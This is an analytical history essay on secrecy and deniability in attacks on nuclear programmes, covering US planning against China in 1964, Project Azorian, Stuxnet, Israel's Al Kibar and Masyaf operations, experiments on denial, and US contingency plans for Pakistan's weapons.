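Robert Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation for four or five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, in worse conditions. To stop China for good, it would have to destroy the laboratories and probably kill the scientists as well, which he thought would be even harder to justify.

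He and the officials he consulted looked at several ways of doing it.

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Complete destruction would need a heavy attack deep inside China, which could look like the start of a general war |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the bombers, so the American part would be obvious |
| Agents already in China | The United States had none who could do it |
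| Sabotage team parachuted in from Taiwan | About 100 men might overwhelm the guards and break key equipment before being killed, but several sites would need hitting almost at once |

Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible option, and the sabotage team was the only form of it he thought worth pursuing. But he preferred to use it only if China attacked a neighbour first. An unprovoked raid might bring retaliation against Taiwan, and few people would believe that Taiwan had acted without American approval.

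Johnson's study also considered secrecy. He thought a public warning would lead China to put air defences around its plants. A leaked warning would be little better, since reporters would at once ask the government to confirm it. But he thought it might be useful to let China discover, through a leak, that Taiwanese pilots were training to bomb its nuclear sites. He also thought China might keep quiet about a successful raid, which would be the kind of silence between rivals that Carson describes. Johnson saw a drawback for the attacker, because China could make superficial repairs and American photographs might then not show whether the reactor still worked.

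Johnson thought the harm from a Chinese bomb (H in the rule s·H > K + e·W) was modest and the chance of removing it (s) was doubtful. He concluded that the danger did not justify great political costs or high military risks.

Some officials disagreed. McGeorge Bundy complained that a paper summarising Johnson's views on a nuclear China played down the problem too much. George Rathjens of the government's arms control agency argued later in 1964 that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to the effect on other countries, because destroying the plants might keep India from building its own bomb.

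Johnson's strongest argument was probably that the Americans did not know what to hit. He warned that photographs could miss small reactors and could not identify laboratories. The Americans knew even less than he realized. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson described the plant as incomplete, but it had made its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium three months before he finished writing. There was no plutonium reactor at Baotou, so a successful commando raid there would have left the source of the bomb's fuel untouched.

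### The decision and the test

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, that looked like part of a nuclear test site. On 15 September McCone, Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara met at the State Department. They preferred to let the test happen rather than attack China without provocation, but thought the United States might attack the nuclear sites if the two countries began fighting for some other reason. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about a joint warning or even joint military action. President Johnson, seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, approved their recommendations the same day.

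Bundy met with Dobrynin ten days later but made no progress. The ambassador seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. When Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, raised the subject of action against the plants, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

American officials then deliberately disclosed another secret, the coming Chinese test. A State Department official indirectly passed word of it to CBS News, and on 29 September 1964 the department's spokesman said publicly that China might soon explode a device. The officials hoped this would make the test less of a shock. China exploded its bomb on 16 October. Aircraft collected debris from the cloud, and within days American scientists found, to their surprise, that the bomb contained uranium rather than plutonium.

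President Johnson played the test down, and most governments reacted calmly. But Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, describe a cable reporting that Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president, challenged the United States to give him the means to destroy the plants. Some Americans also remained interested in an attack. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the sites would be worth hitting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. But Johnson avoided anything that could start a war with China, and the United States never attacked the sites. In 1969 the Soviet Union, by then fighting China on their common border, also threatened the Chinese programme.

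Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Nobody can check that directly, but the forecasts of China's behaviour can be compared with what happened. Robert Johnson and the intelligence analysts who agreed with him predicted that the bomb would not make China attack its neighbours wholesale, and they proved much more accurate on this than Kennedy and Bundy.

### How well the China secret held

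The cover note to Johnson's study lists 19 recipients across the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House. The number of people who knew must have been much larger, since it also included the staff who had commented on drafts, the military planners, officials in Taiwan and at least two senior Soviets.

The secret had partly come out before Johnson began writing that study. In September and October 1963 Stewart Alsop, a columnist with good contacts in the White House, told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from becoming a nuclear power by whatever means were necessary. He also called the attack technically easy. He exaggerated, since Kennedy had decided nothing and his planners were finding the problem hard. But anyone in Beijing who read the magazine could have learned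 that Washington was considering an attack.

The columns led to no wider exposure. They included no documents, and readers had little way to tell inside knowledge from opinion. Public proof came only in 1988, when the historian Gordon Chang published an article based on government records. McGeorge Bundy dismissed the episode that year as talk without serious planning. A decade later the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quoted a note in which Bundy wrote that he was "for this", and presented it as support for a strike. Burr and Richelson read the note more cautiously, because he may have meant only that he wanted more analysis.

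Johnson's full study was still secret in 2000, 36 years after he finished it. No public documentation of the planning appeared for 25 years after mid-1963, although the press reported the idea behind it within a few months.

### Raising K-129

The Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific in 1968. The Soviet navy searched for it without success, but the Americans found it and hoped to recover its nuclear missiles and code equipment. A sunken warship normally still belongs to its state, so raising this one without Soviet consent was a kind of seizure. It was an unusually safe one because nobody was guarding the wreck and the Soviets did not know where it was.

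The submarine's depth made it hard to recover. *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in the CIA's own journal, puts the wreck nearly 17,000 feet (about five kilometres) down and its weight at 2,000 tons. No ship had previously been salvaged from deeper than 245 feet. For Project Azorian, the CIA had a ship specially built to lower a giant claw on a string of pipe. Bennett (2024), a historian who edited the official documents on the project, describes how the claw grabbed a section of the submarine and slowly raised it.

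The CIA could not hide such a ship, so it needed a cover story. Howard Hughes, a billionaire known for secrecy and odd ventures, lent his name, and the vessel went to sea as the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly to mine metals from the ocean floor. The story fit what observers would see, because a mining ship would also need a long string of pipe and stay over one remote spot for weeks. The claw came up through an opening in the bottom of the hull, out of sight of other vessels.

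The project needed a shipyard, an offshore drilling company, the aerospace firm Lockheed to build the claw, and well over a hundred people on board. A welder in the shipyard could do his job while believing the mining story, but the engineers who designed the claw had to know the shape and weight of what it would hold. The cover story therefore kept the truth from some of the workforce, but many of the people who knew it were outside the government.

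Soviet ships followed the *Glomar Explorer* at sea. Its crew blocked the helicopter pad with crates in case the Russians tried to storm the ship, according to History News Network, but they never did. In August 1974 the claw brought up part of the submarine, but another part broke off and fell back to the sea floor. The crew found the bodies of six Soviet sailors in the wreckage and buried them at sea.

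How much else the CIA recovered remains unclear. In June 1975 Henry Kissinger told President Gerald Ford, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that the recovered part had been significant enough to justify planning a second attempt. Historians and journalists have mostly concluded that the most sensitive equipment stayed on the seabed. Both could be true, because a disappointing first recovery would also have been a reason to try again.

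### The burglary and the second attempt

In June 1974, just before the ship sailed, burglars broke into offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole secret documents. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian* recounts that one of the documents linked Hughes and the CIA to the ship. The agency was desperate to get it back and called in the FBI, which brought in the Los Angeles police. The search drew attention, and by autumn reporters were hearing rumours. William Colby, by then the CIA's director, personally asked those who had the story not to publish it, and for some months they agreed.

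Ford approved preparations for the second attempt on 6 February 1975. The next day the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the CIA had hired Hughes to raise a Soviet submarine, but wrongly placed the wreck in the Atlantic. Colby and his colleagues persuaded many editors to print nothing further, until the columnist Jack Anderson announced that he would reveal the details on 18 March. The rest of the press then published too.

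The American government went on preparing. Kissinger explained to Ford that stopping abruptly would have confirmed the stories, and that they could not yet be sure how Moscow would react. The Soviet government said little in public, but privately it expressed concern about American intentions and asked about the bodies. It also sent an ocean-going tug, which reached the site on 28 March and stayed.

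The tug's presence was enough to stop the lift. A ship with kilometres of pipe hanging beneath it cannot easily get out of the way, and Kissinger warned that another vessel could wreck the lift by coming too close or "inadvertently" bumping into the ship. He also feared a confrontation with the Soviet navy. On 5 June the 40 Committee, the group of senior officials who reviewed covert operations, reluctantly and unanimously recommended abandoning the attempt. Ford agreed on 16 June.

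The Soviet government protected its wreck without firing a shot or making a public accusation. Carson's theory would predict that restraint, but Moscow also had less reason to be angry than a state under attack. It had lost part of a wreck that it could not have raised itself, and it needed only a tug and its crew to prevent further losses.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Reporters then requested government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied to one request that it could neither confirm nor deny any connection with the ship. People still call this kind of answer a "Glomar response", as Gizmodo's *That Time the CIA and Howard Hughes Tried to Steal* explains. The best-known request came from the journalist Harriet Phillippi, who wanted records of Colby's efforts to keep the press quiet. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could sometimes refuse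 even to say whether records existed, but required it to explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

The reply works only if an agency also uses it when there is nothing to hide. If the CIA said "we have no such records" whenever that was true, any refusal to answer would reveal that it had some. So to protect real operations, it must also refuse to answer questions about operations that never happened, which makes it harder for historians to tell a secret from a rumour.

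By 1975 the reply could no longer keep the submarine secret, but it could still protect details and spare the Soviet government an official American admission that might have demanded a response. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Gone fishing* reports that for more than 30 years the CIA would not confirm the barest facts of what everyone already knew. In February 2010 the agency released a censored 50-page article from its internal journal. The National Security Archive's *Project Azorian* (2010) adds that CIA reviewers were then insisting that a veteran of the project could not publish a third of his memoir.

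### Why the paper secret lasted longer

Part of the difference is the number of people. The model in the previous section gave each person a single chance of revealing a plan. It is more realistic to give each person a chance p of doing so in every year. A secret that n people hold for t years then survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

As an invented example, suppose p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is 1 in 10,000. If 100 people must keep a study secret for 25 years, or 2,500 person-years, the chance that it stays secret is 78 percent. If 2,000 people must keep an operation secret for five years, or 10,000 person-years, the chance is 37 percent. The operation is more likely to leak even though it has to stay secret for only a fifth as long.

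The trouble in 1974 began with a burglary, not with an engineer who talked. Burglars stole a document from a private company's office, and more people learned that there was a secret because of the search for it. While a study can stay in government safes, an operation leaves paper with suppliers, banks and insurers, who rarely guard it as well as a ministry would.

A tip about the submarine was also easier to follow up than a tip about China's bomb. Alsop's columns and the first *Los Angeles Times* story each got the main point roughly right and something important wrong. But the newspaper's readers could look for a real ship with a real owner and ask what it had been doing, while Alsop's readers had only his word about what some officials intended. Likewise, the Soviet government could respond to the news about K-129 by sending a tug, but a rumour about American intentions gave China no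 particular place or date to watch.

An attack on China's bomb program would not necessarily have been easier to keep secret than Azorian. If Kennedy had ordered the commando raid, the government would have had to train the men, supply aircraft and rehearse, and keeping the secret would have been much more like keeping Azorian's. The submarine project stayed secret for as long as the first attempt needed. Soviet sailors watched the ship but did not stop the lift. The leak ruined only the second attempt, which had to return to the same place.

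Two cases are too few to tell how much of this was luck. Azorian might have stayed secret for years without the burglary, and a disgruntled official could have leaked the China planning in 1964. The cases also differ in more than one being a plan and the other an operation at sea. In particular, reporters were more willing to expose the CIA in 1975, after Vietnam and Watergate, than they had been in 1963.

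### The secrets that nobody has exposed

A larger problem is that historians never see plans that were neither leaked nor released from the archives, so leaks look more common than they are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government made 100 such plans and 10 of them leaked. Suppose that it later declassified a fifth of the other 90, which is 18. Historians would know of 28 plans, of which 10 had leaked, and would put the leak rate at 36 percent when the true figure was 10. In general, if a share L of plans leaks and a government releases a share D of the rest, the rate that historians see is

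L ÷ (L + (1 − L)D).

If D is 1, they see the true rate. As D approaches zero, nearly every plan they know of is one that leaked. Nobody outside the government knows D, so outsiders can't correct for it. D surely also varies by country. The United States releases far more than China or Russia, which is one reason both cases here are American.

These figures also err in the opposite direction, because they count only leaks that became public. A spy who copies a plan does not want it published, and the state that receives it may quietly move its weapons and never reveal why. Some plans that seem to have stayed secret may have been known to the government they targeted. American files cannot settle whether China had learned of the planning in 1964.

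Historians know this case well, but the record is incomplete. Details of the joint planning group with Taiwan have not come to light. In November 1963 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent his colleagues a study on preventing or delaying China's bomb, which may have been the first to examine covert action against the programme in detail. When Burr and Richelson published their collection of documents in 2001, they had the covering memo but did not know whether any copy of the study had survived.

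## Iran's centrifuges and Syria's secret sites: attacks left unclaimed

An attack that wrecks a plant is harder to hide than a plan in a safe, because the owner will notice the damage. But the attacker can still refuse to admit responsibility. Governments often hope this silence will spare them retaliation, much as Carson argues that secrecy keeps wars small. Three operations give some evidence on whether silence prevents retaliation: the Stuxnet computer worm broke centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israeli commandos blew up a missile factory in Syria in 2024.

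### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

Natanz was then Iran's main enrichment plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving slightly more U-235 near the middle. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many into cascades. Iran mostly used the IR-1, an old model that broke often.

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread widely but did damage only where it found industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an early version was apparently active by late 2007. It secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Both versions strained the machines until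 some failed.

Meanwhile the code took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw normal readings. The institute thinks the early version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. IR-1s often broke anyway, so the operators could easily blame bad parts or their own mistakes. Stuxnet was therefore clandestine at first, and as long as Iran saw only accidents, it had nobody to retaliate against.

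### About 1,000 machines

IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, so outsiders can estimate the damage. The number installed had risen to 8,692 by November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Over the next few months Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that these machines had broken, at a rate that was unusual even for IR-1 centrifuges. They called their assessment preliminary, and the inspectors who saw that the machines were gone had not seen what broke them.

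It is less clear how long this delayed Iran. In a follow-up report in February 2011, which the Iran Times quotes, the same analysts wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but had not slowed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The remaining machines had kept working. David Sanger of the New York Times later reported an internal American estimate that the whole cyber campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other analysts doubted any lasting delay. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity had continued to grow during the attacks.

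The dispute is partly about what to measure. Losing a thousand centrifuges could delay the plant's expansion without reducing its existing uranium output. The loss would also matter more if Iran could not replace the machines. It proved less serious than it had looked, because Iran had more materials than analysts at the institute estimated. They thought it might have enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. Iran had already deployed 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. On those figures, Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve. But by late 2013 Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1s.

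### How the worm became public

Stuxnet got out of Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. A small security company in Belarus found it in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. Specialists elsewhere, including the American firm Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner, then analyzed the code and concluded that it was designed to sabotage centrifuges. Every infected computer held a copy of the code, so exposing the operation did not require a burglary, as it had with the submarine operation of 1974.

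Iranian officials soon admitted part of the damage. In late 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that a virus had damaged some centrifuges. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, as saying "Westerners sent a virus" to its nuclear sites more than a year earlier. The Iranian government blamed the West before there was any public proof of who was responsible.

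In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built the Stuxnet worm together, in a programme that President George W. Bush started and President Obama expanded. The FBI began looking for his sources. In October 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to making false statements to investigators. He denied being the original source, and Obama pardoned him three months later. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

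### Did Iran retaliate?

In August 2012 malicious software wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A previously unknown group claimed the attack, but American officials attributed it to Iran. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, attackers also flooded the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers often could not log in. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, saying they worked for companies hired by the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

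The evidence that Iran was retaliating is stronger for the attacks on banks than for the attack on Aramco. A secret American intelligence memo from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. The memo also noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar cyberattack in April 2012, four months before the one on Aramco. Iran may have been retaliating for that attack instead when it targeted Aramco.

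Iran had other grievances too. By the summer of 2012 Western governments had cut many Iranian banks off from international finance, and the European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil. A government angry about those sanctions might well target a bank and an oil company even if nobody had sabotaged its centrifuges. The attacks on banks became much more frequent in September 2012, soon after both Sanger's report and the start of the oil embargo.

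Iran probably retaliated for Stuxnet, but only with cyberattacks that it did not claim. No one has shown that it responded with military force.

### Al Kibar and the "zone of denial"

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied files from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was out of his home in Vienna. The files included about three dozen photographs of a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, with North Korean workers at the site. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) uses interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what followed. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up because bombing it later could contaminate the river.

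Olmert first asked Bush to attack the building. The CIA was sure it was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush proposed sending an envoy to demand that Syria dismantle the reactor. Olmert thought President Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Once warned, Assad might also bring in air defences or, as one of Bush's advisers put it, build a kindergarten next door. Robert Johnson had raised the same objection to a public warning in the case of China in 1964. It mattered more here because the attackers had only months.

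Both governments told few people about the planned strike. Israeli ministers signed secrecy pledges, and the American officials who drew up the options could not take documents out of the White House Situation Room. Olmert feared that an American who opposed the strike would leak it. Bush promised him that the plan would not leak, and it didn't.

Israel's planners considered a large air attack, a smaller one and a raid by ground troops. They thought a less conspicuous attack would make retaliation less likely. Assad had broken his obligations by hiding the reactor from the IAEA, so if nobody forced him to explain the attack, he might prefer to keep quiet about it and conceal both his violation and his humiliation. Psychologists who had studied him for the Israeli military agreed that he might, as long as Israel did not corner him by claiming the attack. Israeli security officials called this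 leeway a "zone of denial".

They did not count on it entirely. The cabinet's resolution ordering the strike mentioned the possibility of war, and the military had a plan for one. On the night of 5 September, according to Makovsky, eight aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. The Israeli statement in WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018) mentions only four aircraft. Makovsky reports that the strike killed at least ten workers and perhaps three dozen.

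Syria's state news agency said that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions in empty desert. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations still maintained that the Israelis had bombed nothing. An American analyst who was in Damascus recalled that Syrians believed the government.

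Israel asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing publicly, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to protect the talks about North Korea's own bomb. The Bush administration stayed quiet. Syria is not known to have retaliated, though a Brookings commentary written after the strike considered some kind of retaliation "all but certain". In February 2008, Syria and Israel began indirect peace talks through Turkey.

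### What disclosure changed

American officials described the reactor and the Israeli strike to Congress and the press in April 2008, when retaliation looked less likely and members of Congress were complaining that nobody had briefed them. Syria denied the account but did not retaliate. That August a sniper killed General Mohammed Suleiman, one of the few senior Syrians thought to have known about the reactor. Makovsky attributes the killing to Israel, which has not acknowledged it.

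Israel officially admitted the bombing in March 2018. Assad did not respond to that either, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* (2018). This may suggest that Israel's silence had not been the main thing holding him back, although by 2018 he was fighting a civil war and ten years had passed.

Denial made it harder to learn what Syria had built. Syria cleared the site and at first allowed inspectors only one day there, in June 2008. The full facts emerged only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government wrote to the IAEA in July 2026 to disclose leftover nuclear material, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), and inspectors came in August. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in September that the reactor had been almost complete, according to The Times of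 Israel's *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor bombed by Israel in 2007 was almost complete* (2026).

The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, according to Népszava's *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét* (2026). The uranium could have fuelled a reactor like the one at Al Kibar, though it was not bomb material. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but a large supply of fuel remained in storage for 19 years afterwards.

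By 2026 Israel was threatening to bomb "Site 99", where its officials said Assad had stored nuclear material. Al-Monitor (2026) cites American and Israeli officials who said the IAEA would remove the material by agreement with Syria. Syria, however, said any such material would stay in its custody under international safeguards, according to KSL's *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad*.

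### The Masyaf raid

The factory near Masyaf, in western Syria, was deep inside a mountain, where bombs might not have destroyed it. Israel says Iran built it to make precision missiles for Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms. The Israeli military began planning the raid in 2017, after an air strike had destroyed an earlier plant above ground, according to the Latin Times. On 8 September 2024, Israeli troops landed by helicopter about 200 kilometres from Israel, blew up the factory and left.

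The Aviationist's *Israel Reveals Daring Raid on Iranian Missile Factory Deep Inside Syria* (2025) reports that just over 120 troops took part in the raid, which lasted two and a half hours. About 100 came from the commando unit Shaldag and the rest from a rescue unit. None of them was hurt, according to The War Zone's *Inside Israel’s Commando Raid On Iran’s Underground Missile Factory In Syria*. All these details, and the claim that the factory was about to start production, come from the Israeli military, which published them with video it had selected. Syria's health minister said at the time that Israeli attacks in the area had killed 18 people, and a monitoring group based in Britain counted more. Both figures include people killed in the air strikes that accompanied the raid.

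Syrian state media reported only air strikes, but within days journalists had learned that troops had landed. The Israeli government said nothing until 2 January 2025, when it gave what *Israel Confirms Commando Raid Destroyed Iranian Missile Factory in Syria* (Benson, 2025) calls the first official confirmation. By then Assad had fled to Russia, so the announcement could no longer provoke his government.

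Syria is not known to have retaliated. Its army was worn out after 13 years of civil war. But outsiders could hardly have identified a response to one raid amid so much open fighting. Hezbollah had already been exchanging fire with Israel for 11 months. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024, but said it was avenging the killings of Hezbollah's leader, an Iranian general and the head of the Palestinian group Hamas.

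### Would they have retaliated against an attack that Israel claimed?

Israel immediately claimed its 1981 bombing of Osirak, a reactor that France was helping Iraq build near Baghdad, and defended the attack in a letter to the UN Security Council. Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, notes that the Council unanimously condemned Israel over Osirak but did not even debate Al Kibar. Israel's silence about Al Kibar may have helped, but she also gives other possible reasons. Iraq had declared its reactor to the IAEA, while Syria had hidden its reactor and built it with North Korean help.

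Iraq did not retaliate against Israel either. It was already at war with Iran and could not easily have started another war.

| Attack | When the attacker claimed it | Known response | Other reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | At once | No military response at the time | Iraq was at war with Iran |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | After ten years | None | Israel was much stronger, and Assad wanted talks |
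| Natanz, Iran, about 2007–2010 | Never | Cyberattacks on banks, and possibly on Saudi Aramco | Iran risked war with the United States |
| Masyaf, Syria, 2024 | After four months | None from Syria | Syria's army was exhausted |

The three unclaimed attacks can prove little about whether silence helps, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that holders this weak refrain from a military response 90 percent of the time if silence helps and 70 percent of the time if it makes no difference. Three cases of restraint are then (0.9 ÷ 0.7)³, or about 2.1, times as likely if silence helps, so someone who began with even odds should end up 68 percent confident that it does. But if such holders would refrain 85 percent of the time anyway, the ratio is only about 1.2, and confidence rises only to 54 percent.

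Attackers also choose when to stay silent. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) point out that leaders probably deny an action when they expect denial to work, so real cases make the tactic look more effective than it is. Israel chose silence in 2007 because it expected silence to work, after consulting psychologists about Assad and considering how he had behaved in an earlier crisis. It may have correctly predicted that he wouldn't fight but been wrong about why.

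### Experiments on denial

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who reads about a denial. Bloch and McManus asked Americans to imagine that Iranian warships had sunk two American oil tankers. All participants read that independent observers had identified the ships as Iranian. Some then read that Iran admitted the attack, and others read that Iran denied it. The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for an air strike fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent.

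The main reason for the effect seems to have been doubt about who was responsible. Some participants also thought a denied attack did less harm to America's reputation, or felt less insulted by it. When participants in another version read much stronger evidence, including satellite images and intelligence from other governments, the effect shrank to less than a quarter of its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

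Assad knew who had bombed his reactor in 2007, so doubt cannot explain his restraint, although ordinary Syrians' doubt may have spared him pressure to respond. Bloch and McManus tested outright denials and expect silence to have a smaller effect. The attackers in their study were also much weaker than the United States. They think denial might matter less when the attacker is stronger than the target, as at Natanz and in Syria, because people may then reject escalation as too damaging whether or not the attacker admits anything.

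Other experiments are less encouraging for attackers. Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon had Americans read about an explosion at a NATO base for which Russia was the likely culprit. Bloch and McManus report that whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility made no significant difference to support for an air strike or war. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue in *Can you have it both ways?* that an attack makes people angry, and that angry people confidently blame someone even on thin evidence. If so, people may still blame an attacker that stays silent, or they may blame an innocent state instead.

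*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) argues that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how to respond to an attack that killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. In different versions, the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no known sponsor, and they used either a cyberattack or armed force. About 41 percent of the cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. But 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran when its army was responsible, compared with 7 percent when Iranian-sponsored insurgents were responsible.

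The difference between 41 and 5 percent comes partly from how Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation. They count an armed response to a cyberattack as escalation, but usually not the same response to an armed attack. Under this definition, cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate. To account for this, the researchers compare the cadets' answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent of the cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the definition explains only part of the result.

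The cadets most often responded to a cyberattack with another cyberattack, aimed at the insurgents rather than at a state. Iran responded to Stuxnet in a similar way, using cyberattacks that hit companies and leaving little-known groups to claim responsibility. But the experiment did not include a bombing that the attacker refused to discuss, so its results apply less to Al Kibar and Masyaf.

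## Pakistan: plans to secure an ally's nuclear weapons

Pakistan has been an American partner, on and off, since long before it had the bomb. The United States has nevertheless planned to seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons if the government loses them to a coup, a civil war or terrorists. It has never carried out such a plan, but the outline has been public for about two decades, and Pakistan has had time to react.

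### How the planning became known

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, abandoned the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan, and sided with the United States, though some of his officers disagreed. In *U.S. Needs A Contingency Plan For Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 16 October, Wolfsthal (2001) warned that the soldiers guarding Pakistan's nuclear weapons might not be loyal. He proposed first offering Pakistan help, such as alarm systems and equipment for screening staff. If Pakistan refused, he argued, the United States should prepare forces to find any lost nuclear material and, as a last resort, take it out of the country. Within weeks, Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker that a secret American unit was already exploring such an operation.

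When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had the country's nuclear arsenal moved to at least six secret locations, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

American officials later confirmed the general idea. In January 2005 a member of Congress asked Condoleezza Rice, soon to be secretary of state, what would happen to Pakistan's nuclear weapons after a radical Islamic coup. She replied that "we are prepared to try to deal with it". A 2006 Pentagon review called a nuclear state's loss of control over its weapons one of the greatest dangers facing the United States. Donnelly (2006) wrote in *Bad Options* that the planners had Pakistan specifically in mind.

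In November 2007 Musharraf declared a state of emergency, and eight days later the Washington Post reported on the contingency plans. According to Dawn's account of the story, several former officials described plans to remove a weapon that terrorists were about to obtain. In the best case, Pakistani officers would help. One former official admitted that the United States could not be certain where all the weapons were, and said that trying to seize them "could be very messy". Serving officials told Dawn they did not comment on such reports.

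Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report irresponsible conjecture and said that the country had "adequate retaliatory capacity", according to AFP's *Pakistan warns against nuclear weapons grab* (2007). It also mocked the Americans' admission, asking how people sitting on a mountain could find the weapons if satellites could not.

Two months later, after the assassination of the opposition leader Benazir Bhutto, the State Department's counterterrorism chief, Dell Dailey, told reporters he knew of no compelling reason to intervene. Dailey, a former JSOC commander, said Pakistanis regarded the weapons as a "crown jewel" and would find it very hard to accept foreign guards, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

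### Two stories in 2009

By May 2009 Islamist fighters had taken territory close to Islamabad, the capital. Fox News reported that JSOC had a detailed plan for seizing Pakistan's nuclear weapons and had trained in Nevada for this kind of mission. An unnamed intelligence source who had served in Afghanistan said that small units could seize the weapons, disable them and gather them in one secure place. The source added that satellites could easily track missiles on railway wagons, and that those on trucks were harder to track but stayed fairly near the capital. The source was far more confident than the former official who had spoken to the Washington Post 18 months earlier.

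Benhorin's *US to capture Pakistan's nuclear stockpile if extremists take power* reports that Pakistan called the Fox report "mere fiction". On the record, American officials spoke only of their confidence in Pakistan. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was comfortable that the weapons were secure. Ploughshares Fund's *Talk of U.S. plans to secure Pakistani nuclear weapons 'wildly hypothetical'* reports that a senior defence official dismissed reports about the plans as "wildly hypothetical and speculative", but neither official denied in these remarks that a plan existed.

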